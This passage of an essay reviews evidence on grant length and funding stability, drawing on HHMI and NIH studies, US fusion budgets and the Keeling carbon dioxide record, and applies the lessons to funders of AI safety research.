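*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) examines whether these terms changed the research of 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. Because HHMI did not choose them at random, the paper compares them with 393 NIH-funded scientists in the same subfields who had won prestigious early-career prizes.

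The researchers then adjusted the comparison in two ways. After interviewing HHMI administrators about how they choose, they built a statistical model that estimates each scientist's chance of an appointment from their career age, sex, degree, NIH funding and record of high-impact papers as head of a lab. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled HHMI's choices, a method called propensity-score weighting. They also compared changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. As an invented example, if HHMI investigators went from two top papers a year to five while the weighted prize winners went from two to four, the estimated effect would be one paper a year, because the other two additional papers would probably have come anyway.

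On the researchers' preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's total output by 39 per cent and the number of papers in the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. HHMI investigators also had more failures, publishing 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than any they had written before the appointment. They used newer keywords, moved further from their earlier topics, and were cited in a wider range of journals.

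For three years after the appointment, the two groups produced similar numbers of highly cited papers, with the prize winners very slightly ahead. HHMI investigators took a clear lead only after four or five years. A funder who judged the programme at year three would have concluded that it had no effect. Manso's model predicts this kind of slow start when people explore.

### How much of the effect is real

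Nintil considers a near-doubling of top papers too good to be true, and notes that the study had gathered over 400 citations with hardly anyone trying to find fault with it. The main objection is that HHMI's choices were already much better than the prize winners. Before any weighting, the HHMI average divided by the prize winners' average looks like this:

| | Before appointment | By the end of the career |
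|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| Papers in the most-cited 5% | 1.76 | 2.05 |
| Papers in the most-cited 1% | 2.28 | 2.65 |
| NIH funding | 1.35 | 0.82 |

The gap in top papers widened by about 16 per cent. This figure understates any effect because career totals include papers from before the appointment, but it shows how much of the final difference existed at the start.

Weighting can correct only for what the model contains, and the model explains just 16 per cent of the variation in whom HHMI picked. HHMI's selectors also interview candidates and read their papers. If they can tell a gifted scientist from one who has had a few lucky years, then two people with identical records will perform differently afterwards whoever funds them, because the lucky one will drift back towards their usual level. The prize winners' output of top papers did fall after the appointment date, and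 the researchers don't explain why. The estimate also depends on the method, since plain difference-in-differences gives 43 per cent rather than 96. The researchers acknowledge that their preferred method is more vulnerable than difference-in-differences to trends that began before the appointment.

Azoulay and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. Their charts show the two groups moving in parallel before the appointment. The groups also matched on how new their topics were and how widely other fields cited them, so HHMI hadn't obviously picked people who were already exploring. Adventurous scientists also couldn't simply apply, because universities nominated the candidates and had few slots. Nintil replies that universities will still nominate adventurous people if they know what HHMI likes.

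The researchers put most weight on the failures, because weak papers shouldn't have become more common if HHMI only picked stars and took credit for them. But HHMI investigators wrote 39 per cent more papers overall and 35 per cent more weak ones, so the share of weak papers hardly changed. This is still some evidence of risk-taking, since a prestigious appointment should attract citations and reduce that share, but it is much weaker than the 35 per cent figure suggests by itself. The evidence on novelty is also weak. Nintil points out that the difference in the age of keywords is about 0.027 years, or ten days, and that plain difference-in-differences finds no significant difference.

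The appointment probably did help, but by less than 96 per cent, and that gain can't be credited to longer funding alone. HHMI investigators also got more freedom, better feedback, prestige and probably more money. Many kept their NIH grants, so the study compares HHMI support, often on top of NIH money, with NIH money alone.

### A five-year award with similar freedom

NIH has its own programme for funding people instead of projects, the Director's Pioneer Award, which pays about $700,000 a year for five years and cannot be renewed. Comparing Pioneers with HHMI investigators therefore gives some idea of what HHMI's extra years add. Nintil reviews an evaluation of 35 Pioneers from 2004 to 2006, which compared them with HHMI investigators, finalists who narrowly missed the award, similar scientists on R01s and randomly chosen R01 holders. The evaluators counted citations and asked 94 experts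 to rate 1,923 papers.

Pioneers and HHMI investigators performed about equally well. Both did better than the finalists, who did slightly better than the matched R01 holders. The experts rated HHMI papers somewhat higher for impact and innovation. HHMI investigators also did more work with difficult or unproven techniques, while Pioneers did more work close to medical use. So the longer horizon may move people towards foundational work, but the two programmes also choose different people.

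If ten or more secure years were the main cause of HHMI's results, the five-year, non-renewable Pioneer award should have done clearly worse. Azoulay and colleagues expected it to, because Pioneers know they will soon have to compete for ordinary grants again. The small difference suggests that freedom, money or selection explains much of HHMI's results.

The Pioneers published fewer than 300 papers, about half as many as the same money would have produced in randomly chosen R01s, and most random portfolios of equal cost earned more citations in total. But the Pioneers' best papers were better. That trade makes sense for a funder who wants a few outstanding results more than a large volume of sound ones. Most people who fund agent foundations want the outstanding results, because ten mediocre definitions of good reasoning are worth very little.

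Some of the research would have happened without the award. Eighty per cent of the applicants NIH rejected pursued their idea at least in part, and 24 per cent did all of it, on other grants or without funding. Safety theorists have fewer other grants available.

Better evidence could exist by now. About 10 per cent of NIH's budget goes to scientists in its own laboratories, who have long-term funding and don't apply for grants, but nobody has established how their work compares with that of similar scientists outside. Canada's medical research agency put about a sixth of its budget into seven-year grants that funded people instead of projects, then dropped them because of concerns about fairness between applicants, apparently without anyone measuring whether the research had improved. Azoulay and colleagues have called for NIH to test reforms by random assignment, as it tests drugs. They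 suggest testing a renewable ten-year grant, judged on boldness instead of preliminary results, with a review after five years.

### Asking professors directly

No funder has assigned the length of grants at random, but Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, randomised the length of hypothetical grants in a survey. They emailed about 132,000 professors at some 150 American universities, and 4,175 research-active professors in all fields answered. The response rate was about 3 per cent, but respondents and non-respondents had similar grants and publications. Correcting for who answered, using randomly assigned reminders and rewards, made little difference to the results.

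Each professor imagined receiving a grant of between $100,000 and $2 million, to spend on any research over two to ten years, and chose the two most important changes it would let them make from a list of five. The table converts the published estimates into the effect of doubling the grant's length or its size:

| Change in research | Chosen by | Twice as long | Twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
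| Expand current projects | 61% | +1.2 points | +1.8 points |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Move to less related topics | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Improve accuracy | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

After correcting for the number of tests, only three effects are distinguishable from chance. Longer grants and larger grants both make professors care less about speed, and larger grants also make them expand what they already do. Length and size varied independently, so a longer grant of the same size provided less money per year. Doubling a grant's length at the same yearly budget would combine the effects of length and size, raising the share of professors choosing riskier projects from 53 to about 55 per cent.

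Doubling a grant's length had close to no effect on the appeal of riskier work on average, but it raised that appeal by about 7 points more among tenured professors than among everyone else. Since 59 per cent of the sample had tenure, this implies a rise of roughly 4 points for the tenured and, if anything, a small fall for the rest. When HHMI lengthened its awards from five to seven years, it said that stable support lets researchers take more risk. Based on these answers, the extension would raise a tenured professor's chance of choosing riskier work by about 2 points.

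Myers and Tham suggest that untenured professors face a tenure decision before a long grant runs out, so the extra years don't protect them. The HHMI study fits this explanation, because its scientists either had permanent posts or could expect to get them.

The professors also said how much money they would give up for a longer grant. They were asked to imagine a donor offering a short grant of a stated size and a longer grant, and to name the size of the longer grant that would make the two equally attractive. On average they valued $782,000 over three and a half years about the same as $607,000 over eight, so they would give up roughly $39,000 for each extra year. The estimate from a fitted model is $57,000, or $34,000 without the tenth of respondents who most valued time. These estimates are 4 to 7 per cent of the grant for each extra year. The professors valued an increase in size three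 to four times as much as an equal percentage increase in length.

In 2015 one NIH institute offered scientists something like this trade, with awards that ran about 30 per cent longer than ordinary grants and paid 10 to 20 per cent less. Some scientists welcomed the stability, while others feared having to lay people off. Myers and Tham estimate that moving from an ordinary grant to one of these would change a scientist's chance of choosing any given strategy by about one percentage point. They conclude that a grant's terms affect who applies more than how the winners work.

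These are survey answers that had no consequences for the professors who gave them, and professors may not know how they would behave after five years of secure funding. Still, the researchers were looking for an effect of grant length on risk-taking and had enough respondents to detect a moderately large one.

### What a gap does to a laboratory

Payroll records show much larger effects when the money is late. Tham and colleagues' study of funding gaps covers 33 research-intensive universities, which account for about a third of federal research spending. From 2005 to 2018, it follows about 4,200 people in 600 labs with one R01 and 13,500 people in 1,200 labs with more than one. Like the Howard Hughes study, it compares changes over time.

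This comparison is more convincing, because the labs whose renewal came late weren't worse than the others beforehand. Among labs with one R01, those with a gap had been publishing about 12 papers a year, compared with 9 for the others. Each time a lab had to resubmit its application, its chance of a gap rose by about 12 percentage points, but the results hold after allowing for that. Labs with several R01s serve as a check, because if something else about late renewals were driving people out, it should have affected those labs too, and it didn't.

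About 70 per cent of the graduate students and postdocs whom a funding gap pushed out of work in the United States had left the country, and nearly all published less afterwards. Most faculty who dropped out of the American data kept publishing. Scientists born abroad were about half as likely as Americans to stop working in the country, possibly because their visas tied them to the university. Almost all the foreign-born scientists who did stop had emigrated.

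Among people who stayed in American jobs, those whose labs had a funding gap earned 20 per cent less than those whose labs had none, so they hadn't simply left for better-paid work in industry. Safety researchers often can leave for such work, so a gap might harm their income less than a biologist's but harm their research group more.

Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more measurable damage than gaps of 30 to 90 days. A lab doesn't know when new money will come, and people start looking for jobs before the current money runs out. A safety funder that cuts its decision time from five months to two may therefore not solve the problem, because a grantee whose money has already stopped may lose people anyway.

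Tham estimates that an interrupted lab's spending falls by 50 per cent overall, mostly in payments to staff, from three months before the gap to a year after it. Other grants reduced the fall, because lab heads could move people onto them. Neither study shows that longer grants would have made the research better.

### Paying for five years at once

A funder can protect grantees during a grant by paying it in full at the start. In 2025 NIH began doing this for more of its multi-year grants, which it had mostly paid year by year. Berg, who directed one of the NIH institutes from 2003 to 2011, relates the change to the success rate, the share of applications that win funding, in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* (2026).

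A simplified example shows why the success rate falls. Suppose an agency awards 100 new five-year grants a year, each costing one unit of money a year. In a steady state its budget is 500 units, of which 400 go to grants from earlier years and 100 are free for new ones. If it starts paying for all five years at once, each new grant costs five units and the agency can afford only 20. The next year it can afford 40, because one set of old grants has ended, then 60 and 80, and in the fifth year it is back to 100. Grants last as long as before and the people who hold them are more secure, but over the transition the agency awards 200 fewer grants, two years' worth, and the people who would have held those grants go without.

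If the agency pays even 8 per cent of its new grants up front, the number it can award in the first year falls from 100 to about 76.

NIH awarded 12,588 grants in 2025, against an average of 16,099 over the previous ten years, according to ITIF's *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025), which also reports 24 per cent fewer R01s than expected. If applicants sent in as many proposals as before and one in five used to succeed, a 24 per cent fall in awards would take the success rate to about 15 per cent. The success rate could have fallen further, because rejected applicants tend to apply again. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) reports that the number of awards fell again in 2026.

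Paying up front can't be the only reason NIH made fewer awards. By the summer of 2025 it had committed about 20 per cent less money than a year before, and a government shutdown followed in October and November. HealthDay's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* reports that one institute lacked the staff to process its grants and feared leaving as much as $500 million unspent. But AAMC found that NIH committed its full budget in both years, whereas delays alone would have left money unspent. When an agency spends the same sum on fewer awards, the average award must cost it more that year, which is what happens when it pays up front. *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (Kim, 2026) adds that a nearly unchanged total budget hides much deeper disruption for grantees.

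The policy hurts newcomers, since they hold no grants for it to protect. ITIF found that NIH supported fewer early-career researchers in 2025 than in any similar period since 2016. But in October 2026, NIH announced a record number of grants to early-career investigators (NIH, 2026), so an agency can apparently protect them if it chooses, at the expense of others.

A safety funder would face the same tradeoff only if its budget were flat. Coefficient Giving expects its commitments to roughly triple in 2026, and a funder growing that fast can pay for several years upfront without funding fewer new grantees. Once growth stops, switching to upfront funding would reduce the number of new grantees, just when grantees most want the security of longer grants.

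### What a small safety group can take from this

Grant length alone probably explains only a small part of the Howard Hughes result. Pioneers did almost as well with five years of funding, and the professors in the survey hardly changed their plans when a hypothetical grant was longer. A safety funder that extended its project grants from two years to four but kept everything else the same, including fixed deliverables, shouldn't expect much bolder research. Dropping the deliverables might do more, without requiring a larger budget.

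The survey may understate how much grant length affects safety researchers. On average, outside money paid only about $25,000 of a respondent's $157,000 salary, so for most respondents a grant is money for doing more research. Many safety researchers would have no job without the grant. They have no tenure decision ahead of them, and they must have something to show by the time the grant ends. A longer grant could matter more to them than to an assistant professor, but it could also matter less than it does to a tenured professor, who can fail and still have a salary.

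Groups will also differ in whether they prefer longer or larger grants. Myers and Tham found that researchers value time more, relative to money, if they need little equipment, dislike risk and have trouble raising funds elsewhere. A theory group fits that description, but an interpretability team with a large computing bill would more likely take the money. Researchers who draw more of their own pay from grants also leaned towards money, which is evidence against the idea that grant-funded people mainly want security.

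One clear advantage of longer grants is that they make funding gaps rarer. If one renewal in five brings a gap, as it does at NIH, a group working for ten years has a 20 per cent chance of at least one gap on five-year grants, 59 per cent on two-year grants and 87 per cent on one-year grants.

A small safety group can get much of the same protection without a longer grant if it has two funders whose grants end at different times. With end dates a year apart, its income would stop only if one renewal were still outstanding when the other grant ran out, and half of the funding gaps at NIH ended within 88 days. If only one funder is interested, the nearest substitute is a renewal decision at least six months before the money ends, or wind-down funding like HHMI's two years if the grant isn't renewed.

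## What changing budgets did to fusion research

People often cite fusion as an example of how unsteady funding affects long research, and they are partly right. Fusion researchers depend on machines that take most of a decade to build, and the United States has repeatedly changed its plans partway through building them. By contrast, a biology lab that loses its grant for three months can usually get going again within a year.

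Fusion researchers are trying to get usable energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. Most work with deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because that reaction is the easiest to achieve, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be extremely hot and stay hot and dense long enough for many of them to collide. GAO's *Status Of DOE’s Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983) puts the requirement at about 100 million degrees Celsius and 300 trillion particles per cubic centimetre, held for at least a second.

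A solid wall would cool the fuel, so most researchers hold it with magnets. In a tokamak the fuel circulates in a doughnut-shaped chamber. In a mirror machine it sits in a long tube, where stronger magnets at each end push it back. Larger machines generally keep their heat longer, so physicists build one, measure how the hot gas behaves, and use the results to design a bigger one. Each step is slow. Congress authorised Princeton's Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) in 1975, it first ran in December 1982, and its physicists first used a full deuterium–tritium mixture in late 1993.

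### The 1976 plan and what Congress paid

In 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which became part of the Department of Energy (DOE) a year later, estimated how the date of a working fusion reactor depended on funding. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) describes five levels of effort, called Logics, each leading to a demonstration reactor that would supply electricity. The costs are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from 1978 to the reactor's first operation.

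| Logic | Pace | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | steady research at an arbitrary level | perhaps never | no figure |
| II | moderate growth, one step after another | 2005 | $16.2bn |
| III | aggressive | 1998 | $15.5bn |
| IV | accelerated | 1993 | $14.8bn |
| V | maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1bn |

A faster programme costs less until Logic V, where the planners wanted to build many machines in parallel. Under Logic III, operations make up 58 per cent of the cost. The government would have to pay for them every year until the reactor ran, so a slower programme would mean funding the same laboratories for longer.

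The administration chose a slower pace than Logic III, and Congress objected and added money, according to Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, a history by the Congressional Research Service. But actual budgets soon fell far behind. PPPL's *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*, from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, lists what the government spent each year along with a price index. Converted to 1978 dollars, the magnetic fusion budgets compare with Logic III like this:

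| Fiscal year | Logic III | Actual | Actual as a share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $410m | $332m | 81% |
| 1980 | $427m | $297m | 70% |
| 1983 | $715m | $322m | 45% |
| 1986 | $794m | $229m | 29% |
| 1990 | $746m | $173m | 23% |
| 1995 | $1,041m | $166m | 16% |
| 1998 | $654m | $105m | 16% |

Over the 21 years, the government spent about $4.6 billion, or 30 per cent of what Logic III required. If it had kept the budget at the 1978 level, it would have spent $7 billion. At the 1998 rate, it would have needed another century to spend the remaining $10.9 billion.

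### A twenty-year goal with yearly money

Congress had planned to increase fusion funding. The *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* set a goal of an engineering test machine by 1990 and a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. It called for 25 per cent budget increases in 1982 and 1983 and a doubling of the budget within seven years. Congress concluded in the act that money, not technical barriers, was limiting progress. DOE had argued against an earlier version as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980).

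However, the Act contained almost no money. Its last section authorised only whatever sums later annual acts might provide. President Carter signed it in October 1980 and lost the election a month later. By 1983 the budget was 24 per cent below the level in the Act, according to GAO, and DOE no longer planned to build either the engineering machine or the demonstration plant. It proposed a single intermediate-size reactor instead, but never built it. By 1988 the budget was $331 million, compared with the $788 million before inflation planned in the Act.

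Fusion funding was cut because oil had become cheap again, not because anything had gone badly wrong in the laboratories. The Department of Energy (1985) explained in its next plan that there was "less urgency" about an energy system based on fusion. Other energy research was cut too. Federal spending on all civilian energy research fell from about $9.9 billion in 1978 to $1.9 billion in 1998, in 2020 dollars, according to Visualizing Energy's *Is U.S. Department of Energy spending aligned with the nation's needs?*. That is a fall of 81 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for magnetic fusion.

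Fusion research lost funding because the government came to think it would need the results later than it had expected. Long-horizon safety research could lose funding for the opposite reason, as funders' timelines shorten and they come to think they need results sooner.

### The mirror machine

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California began building the Mirror Fusion Test Facility in 1977. It had only just received money for a smaller machine, the Tandem Mirror Experiment, meant to show whether the approach worked. Good results from the smaller machine led to a major redesign of the large one during construction. The finished facility had a vacuum vessel 58 metres long and the largest set of superconducting magnets in the world, and it cost $372 million, according to LLNL's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion*.

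Livermore dedicated its MFTF-B fusion machine on 21 February 1986, and DOE put it into storage the next day, according to *The MFTF-B story* (2013), a post by the fusion physicist Charles Armentrout on the blog Last Tech Age. Engineers had run the machine's systems at full operating level, but without any plasma, the hot gas it was built to study, Karpenko, Kozman and Zbasnik report in *Structural aspects of MFTF-B integrated system tests*. The laboratory had not planned to start experiments until 1988, according to a 1985 status paper, *Mirror Fusion Test Facility (MFTF-B)*.

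Armentrout, who worked on a rival tokamak at the time, blames politics and denies that mirrors ever lost a fair scientific contest. William Labiak, who worked on the mirror machine from 1977 to 1986, disagreed in a comment on the post, calling the machine "an engineering triumph" whose scientific problems caused the political ones. The design relied on an extra barrier of magnets and heating to keep the plasma in. When physicists tried this on an upgraded version of the smaller machine, the plasma leaked out too fast.

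If Labiak is right, closing the machine may have been sensible. DOE could not recover the $372 million, and running the machine would have needed about 180 people in a year when the magnetic fusion budget fell by $68 million. But the option to stop is most valuable while there is still money to save, and DOE used it after construction was complete. It could have waited for the small experiment's results before starting the big one, or stopped once those results proved disappointing. It could also have paid for two more years and got some data. As late as 1983, its officials told GAO they would demonstrate the scientific feasibility of mirrors before choosing between the two designs.

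The cuts also narrowed the field. US managers protected the tokamak by taking money from other magnetic designs, according to *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004). Dean chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan and later ran an association that promotes fusion. DOE's own energy research advisory board had warned that focusing too early might delay an attractive commercial reactor if the conventional tokamak turned out not to be the best choice (ERAB, 1986).

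### Leaving ITER and coming back

After Reagan and Gorbachev met in 1985, the United States, the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan began to design ITER, a large tokamak meant to produce far more fusion power than it took to heat the fuel. The United States also designed two successors to TFTR on its own. DOE cancelled the first in the early 1990s, and the second ended in 1995, when Congress cut the fusion budget by about a third. DOE closed TFTR in 1997, and in 1998 Congress told it to leave ITER.

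According to Rowberg, a Senate committee hesitated over the second American machine in 1993 because other countries had not committed to building ITER. In 1998 the House committee doubted whether those countries were "willing and able to meet their commitments", and Congress withdrew the United States from ITER.

The remaining partners redesigned ITER to cost roughly half as much. The United States rejoined in 2003 and signed the construction agreement in 2006 with six other members. A year later Congress provided about $11 million of the $160 million the administration had requested for that year's contribution.

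### What steadier programmes achieved

Europe's large tokamak, JET, started up in England in 1983, six months after TFTR. Their early results were similar. TFTR reached 10.7 megawatts of fusion power in 1994, and JET reached 16 megawatts in 1997, about two-thirds of the power used to heat its fuel. TFTR had closed by then, while European funders kept JET going for another 26 years. JET's physicists lined it with the metals planned for ITER, learned to run it without damaging the lining, and in 2023 produced 69 megajoules in about five seconds. That was three times the energy of its best run in 1997, though JET never produced more energy than it consumed.

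Wendelstein 7-X, in Germany, is a stellarator. It confines its fuel with twisted magnets, whereas a tokamak relies partly on an electric current through the fuel, so in principle a stellarator can run continuously. Construction began in the 1990s, and the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics expected to finish in 2006. The magnets were so hard to make that the machine first ran in December 2015, at about twice the original budget. It has since held a plasma for eight minutes, and in 2025 it set a record for performance in long runs. A funder that judged it on its milestones in 2006 would have had good reason to cancel what became one of the most successful machines in the field.

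### Was fusion late because it was underfunded?

Many fusion supporters circulate a chart showing actual budgets far below those in the 1976 plan. They argue that there is no reactor because the government paid less than a third of what physicists said one would cost. The evidence for this is good, though limited. The United States never built the three machines planned between TFTR and commercial power. Researchers improved tokamaks enormously while money was plentiful, and Dean thinks the cancelled domestic successor to TFTR would probably have reached ignition, the point at which a fusion reaction heats itself.

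Nobody tested the technical assumptions in ERDA's fusion plan, and they look optimistic. For tokamaks under Logic III, the planners expected a demonstration reactor in 1995 if early results were good, 1998 in the reference case and 2005 if they were poor. That is a range of only ten years, and half a century later nobody has built the reactor. Target dates had also slipped while budgets were growing fast. In 1974 the government's fusion managers moved the target for the demonstration reactor from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s, and Congress responded by adding money. GAO (1979) told Congress that the date when fusion would become commercially viable was unknown.

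The machines that did get their money were often late too. DOE hoped that in 1986 TFTR would produce as much fusion power as it took to heat the fuel. In its best result, eight years later, it produced about a quarter as much. The National Ignition Facility, a laser at Livermore that crushes pellets of fuel, was funded by the nuclear weapons programme, which had more money. Spending on this kind of fusion rose from $177 million in 1995 to $508 million in 1999, while magnetic fusion lost a third of its budget. The laser's builders aimed for ignition in about 2010 and achieved it in December 2022.

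ITER is the hardest case for the underfunding argument to explain, because seven members committed by treaty to build it and it has still run late and over budget. In 2006 they expected to spend about €5 billion and start the machine in 2016. The schedule proposed in 2024 has research starting in 2034 and deuterium–tritium operation in 2039, and would add €5 billion to a cost that was already several times the original estimate. Some of the delay and extra cost came from politics, since every member insisted on making parts, and does not show that the physics is harder than planned. But a government that had committed itself to Logic III would have faced plenty of political problems too.

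Logic III needed three more large reactors after TFTR, each drawing on results from the one before. If each had come nine years late, as Wendelstein did, the 1998 reactor would have arrived in 2025. This crude estimate gives a sense of how much the chart leaves out. The low budgets are enough to explain why the United States had no demonstration reactor in 1998, but the record of the better-funded machines suggests that it would not have had one even with the money.

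### What outlived the closures

Within three years, researchers took $11 million worth of magnets from Livermore's mirror machine to test superconducting material for ITER, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*. A national computing centre that opened at Livermore in 1974 to serve fusion researchers also survived and now serves scientists in many other fields. LLNL counts it among the main legacies of the mirror programme.

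A smaller closure was that of Alcator C-Mod, a compact tokamak at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that used unusually strong magnetic fields. In 2012 the administration proposed closing it, partly to find money for ITER. Congress kept it running for a few more years, and on its last day, 30 September 2016, the team set a world record for plasma pressure. After the closure, members of the MIT group founded Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) in 2018. *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (Graziano, 2026), written for CFS, describes this history.

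High-temperature superconductors made CFS possible, and nobody had them in 1976. Physicists discovered them in 1986, and manufacturers later learned to make them into tape that carries large currents in very strong magnetic fields. For a tokamak of a given size, fusion power rises with roughly the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives about 16 times the power. A machine much smaller than ITER might therefore do a similar job. Most of the work on these superconductors was done outside fusion, and a larger fusion budget in the 1980s might have produced a series of very large reactors with the older magnets.

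Investors put $1.8 billion into Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) in 2021, $863 million in 2025 and another $1 billion in August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). The company is building a tokamak called SPARC to produce more fusion energy than goes into heating the fuel. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) acknowledges that only the National Ignition Facility has done that so far. In April 2025 its laser delivered 2.08 megajoules to a pellet, which released 8.6, although the laser draws far more than that from the grid. CFS has also applied to connect its first power plant to the grid in the 2030s (August, 2026, *Less Than 10 Years?*), but no fusion machine has yet supplied electricity to anyone.

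The American public programme still runs two medium-sized machines for short experiments and relies on other countries for long ones, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request*. SPARC's builders would probably still be waiting if they had needed the department to finance the next machine. They found a second funder with different reasons for paying, which is rare for basic research and would be even rarer for a theory of agency that can't be sold.

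### Machines and people

Fusion supports a narrower conclusion than its advocates usually draw. Steady funding prevents the waste of capital that sudden cuts cause, which is worst just after construction ends, when the funder has spent nearly all the money and has no results yet. It gave JET's physicists time to learn things that TFTR's could not, and it kept Wendelstein going through nine years of delay. But it did not keep ITER on schedule, and it might have kept the mirror programme going after its physics had failed.

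AI safety research has few machines like these. A theory group's costs are mostly salaries, so a funder that stops in year four saves nearly all the cost of years five and six and leaves no half-built reactor behind. Stopping is therefore cheaper than it was in fusion, but the loss is harder to see, because the group's main asset is what its members know. That knowledge can't be stored for three years and then salvaged, as equipment can.

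The MIT group kept its knowledge because many of its members had a university to return to when the machine closed, and because investors arrived within two years. Safety researchers at a small charity have no university to return to. A funder that wants to leave a programme without destroying it could offer wind-down money, as HHMI does, and ask the group to spend it on finishing its most informative experiment and writing up what went wrong.

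## How climate science keeps its models and records going

If climate scientists stop measuring the air for a year, they can never recover that year's readings, and the readings from before and after the gap become harder to compare. A fusion laboratory that closes a machine, by contrast, can pay to build another one later. Climate science also depends on models that programmers have been extending for decades, so it needs people who understand the old code.

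### The Mauna Loa record

Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii in 1958, and the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego still runs the programme. As a young researcher in Los Angeles, he had found that air far from forests and cities always held about 310 parts per million (ppm) of the gas. His research director got the first money for the work from a foundation that car and oil companies had created to study the city's smog, according to a history from the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

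Roger Revelle, who brought Keeling to Scripps, wanted large surveys of the air and ocean about once a decade, according to the Scripps CO2 Program's *Keeling Curve Lessons*. Such surveys would have been easy to misread, because carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa swings by about 6 ppm within each year as northern plants grow and decay, and in the early 1960s the underlying rise was less than 1 ppm a year. Someone comparing samples from May 1960 and September 1965 would have concluded that the gas was declining. Keeling's continuous measurements showed both the swing and the rise within a year or two.

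A long series also needs a fixed standard. Laboratories calibrate their analysers with tanks of air whose carbon dioxide content has already been measured very precisely, so a small error in that measurement looks like a change in the atmosphere. *How the dismantling of NOAA threatens the Keeling Curve* (Morgan and Keeling, 2025), by two Scripps scientists, explains that even the difference between 427.6 and 427.7 ppm matters. A break that scatters the people who maintain the standard therefore makes the old readings less useful too, because nobody can be sure that the new ones are on the same scale. If the standard survives, a short break does much less harm. When lava cut the observatory's road and power in late 2022, scientists measured from the neighbouring volcano, Mauna Kea, until they could return.

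The record has a three-month gap in 1964, after congressional budget cuts shut the programme down. Keeling, who later described these struggles in his memoir *Rewards and Penalties of Monitoring the Earth* (1998), had to fight to restart it. In the 1970s and 1980s, programme officers at the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and ocean agency, tried to move all carbon dioxide monitoring to NOAA. They saw Keeling's measurements as routine work that a science agency had no reason to fund. Their position had some merit, since NOAA had begun its own measurements at Mauna Loa in 1974 and had permanent staff to make them.

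The Department of Energy rescued the Scripps programme but attached odd conditions, including a demand for two new discoveries a year. Morgan and Keeling attribute that demand to an NSF manager, while the memoir attributes it to Oak Ridge, the national laboratory that managed the department's money. No one could have met the demand on schedule, but in the mid-1990s Keeling and colleagues used more than 30 years of supposedly routine data from the programme to show that the northern growing season had lengthened and that northern land and oceans were absorbing more carbon than expected.

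Keeling kept the programme going until his death in 2005 on what Morgan and Keeling call a "hodgepodge of short-term grants". Their chart of its income lists 11 sponsors, including BP, the electricity industry's research institute and Schmidt Sciences, which now also funds AI safety. When one sponsor lost interest, the university could look for another with different reasons to pay. But this programme survived under an unusually stubborn director, and nobody has counted the measurement series that ended because their directors gave up.

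By the Scripps programme's own account, Keeling found it easier to get good reviews than to keep money coming as the agencies' priorities shifted, which complicates the usual complaint that reviewers favour novelty. The most serious threat to the programme came in the early 1980s, when three agencies were coordinating well and had agreed on a single plan. AI safety funders also try to coordinate, which helps them find neglected work, but if they coordinate on which groups to drop, a group that one funder rejects has no other funder to turn to.

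### Two programmes on one mountain

Keeling argued that carbon dioxide was important enough to justify two parallel sets of measurements, since NOAA's programme might also have problems one day. Ralph Keeling made the same case to KPBS (2013), a San Diego broadcaster, adding that the two programmes could check each other's results. By then the Scripps programme was in trouble. It received about $700,000 a year from NSF and the Department of Energy until NSF stopped paying around 2010, according to Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*. Ralph Keeling cut staff and carried on with about $350,000.

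NOAA's funding came under threat in 2025, when the White House proposed a budget that would close the observatory, Ralph Keeling wrote in *Donald Trump's war on climate science has staggering implications* (2025). The administration also considered ending the lease on the NOAA office in Hilo that maintains the measurements, according to Seed Daily. The cuts would have hurt Scripps too, because NOAA gives it an annual grant, runs the observatory, and has staff take samples for it at remote sites. Morgan and Keeling expected that losing NOAA's research arm would probably stop Scripps from updating the record.

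A second programme is worth less the more it shares with the first. Suppose each has a 20 per cent chance of closing within ten years. If the causes are unrelated, there is a 4 per cent chance that both close. If half of each programme's risk comes from a single decision that would close both, the chance is 11 per cent. Morgan and Keeling estimate that fewer than 30 people in the world probably make sustained measurements of this kind, so even two programmes with separate funders draw on the same few experts.

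Congress kept most of NOAA's research money in the budget it passed in January 2026. Revkin describes in *A Vital Challenge* how Ralph Keeling has gathered scientists from several fields into a Keeling Foundation to find steadier support for long-term observation.

### How climate models are paid for

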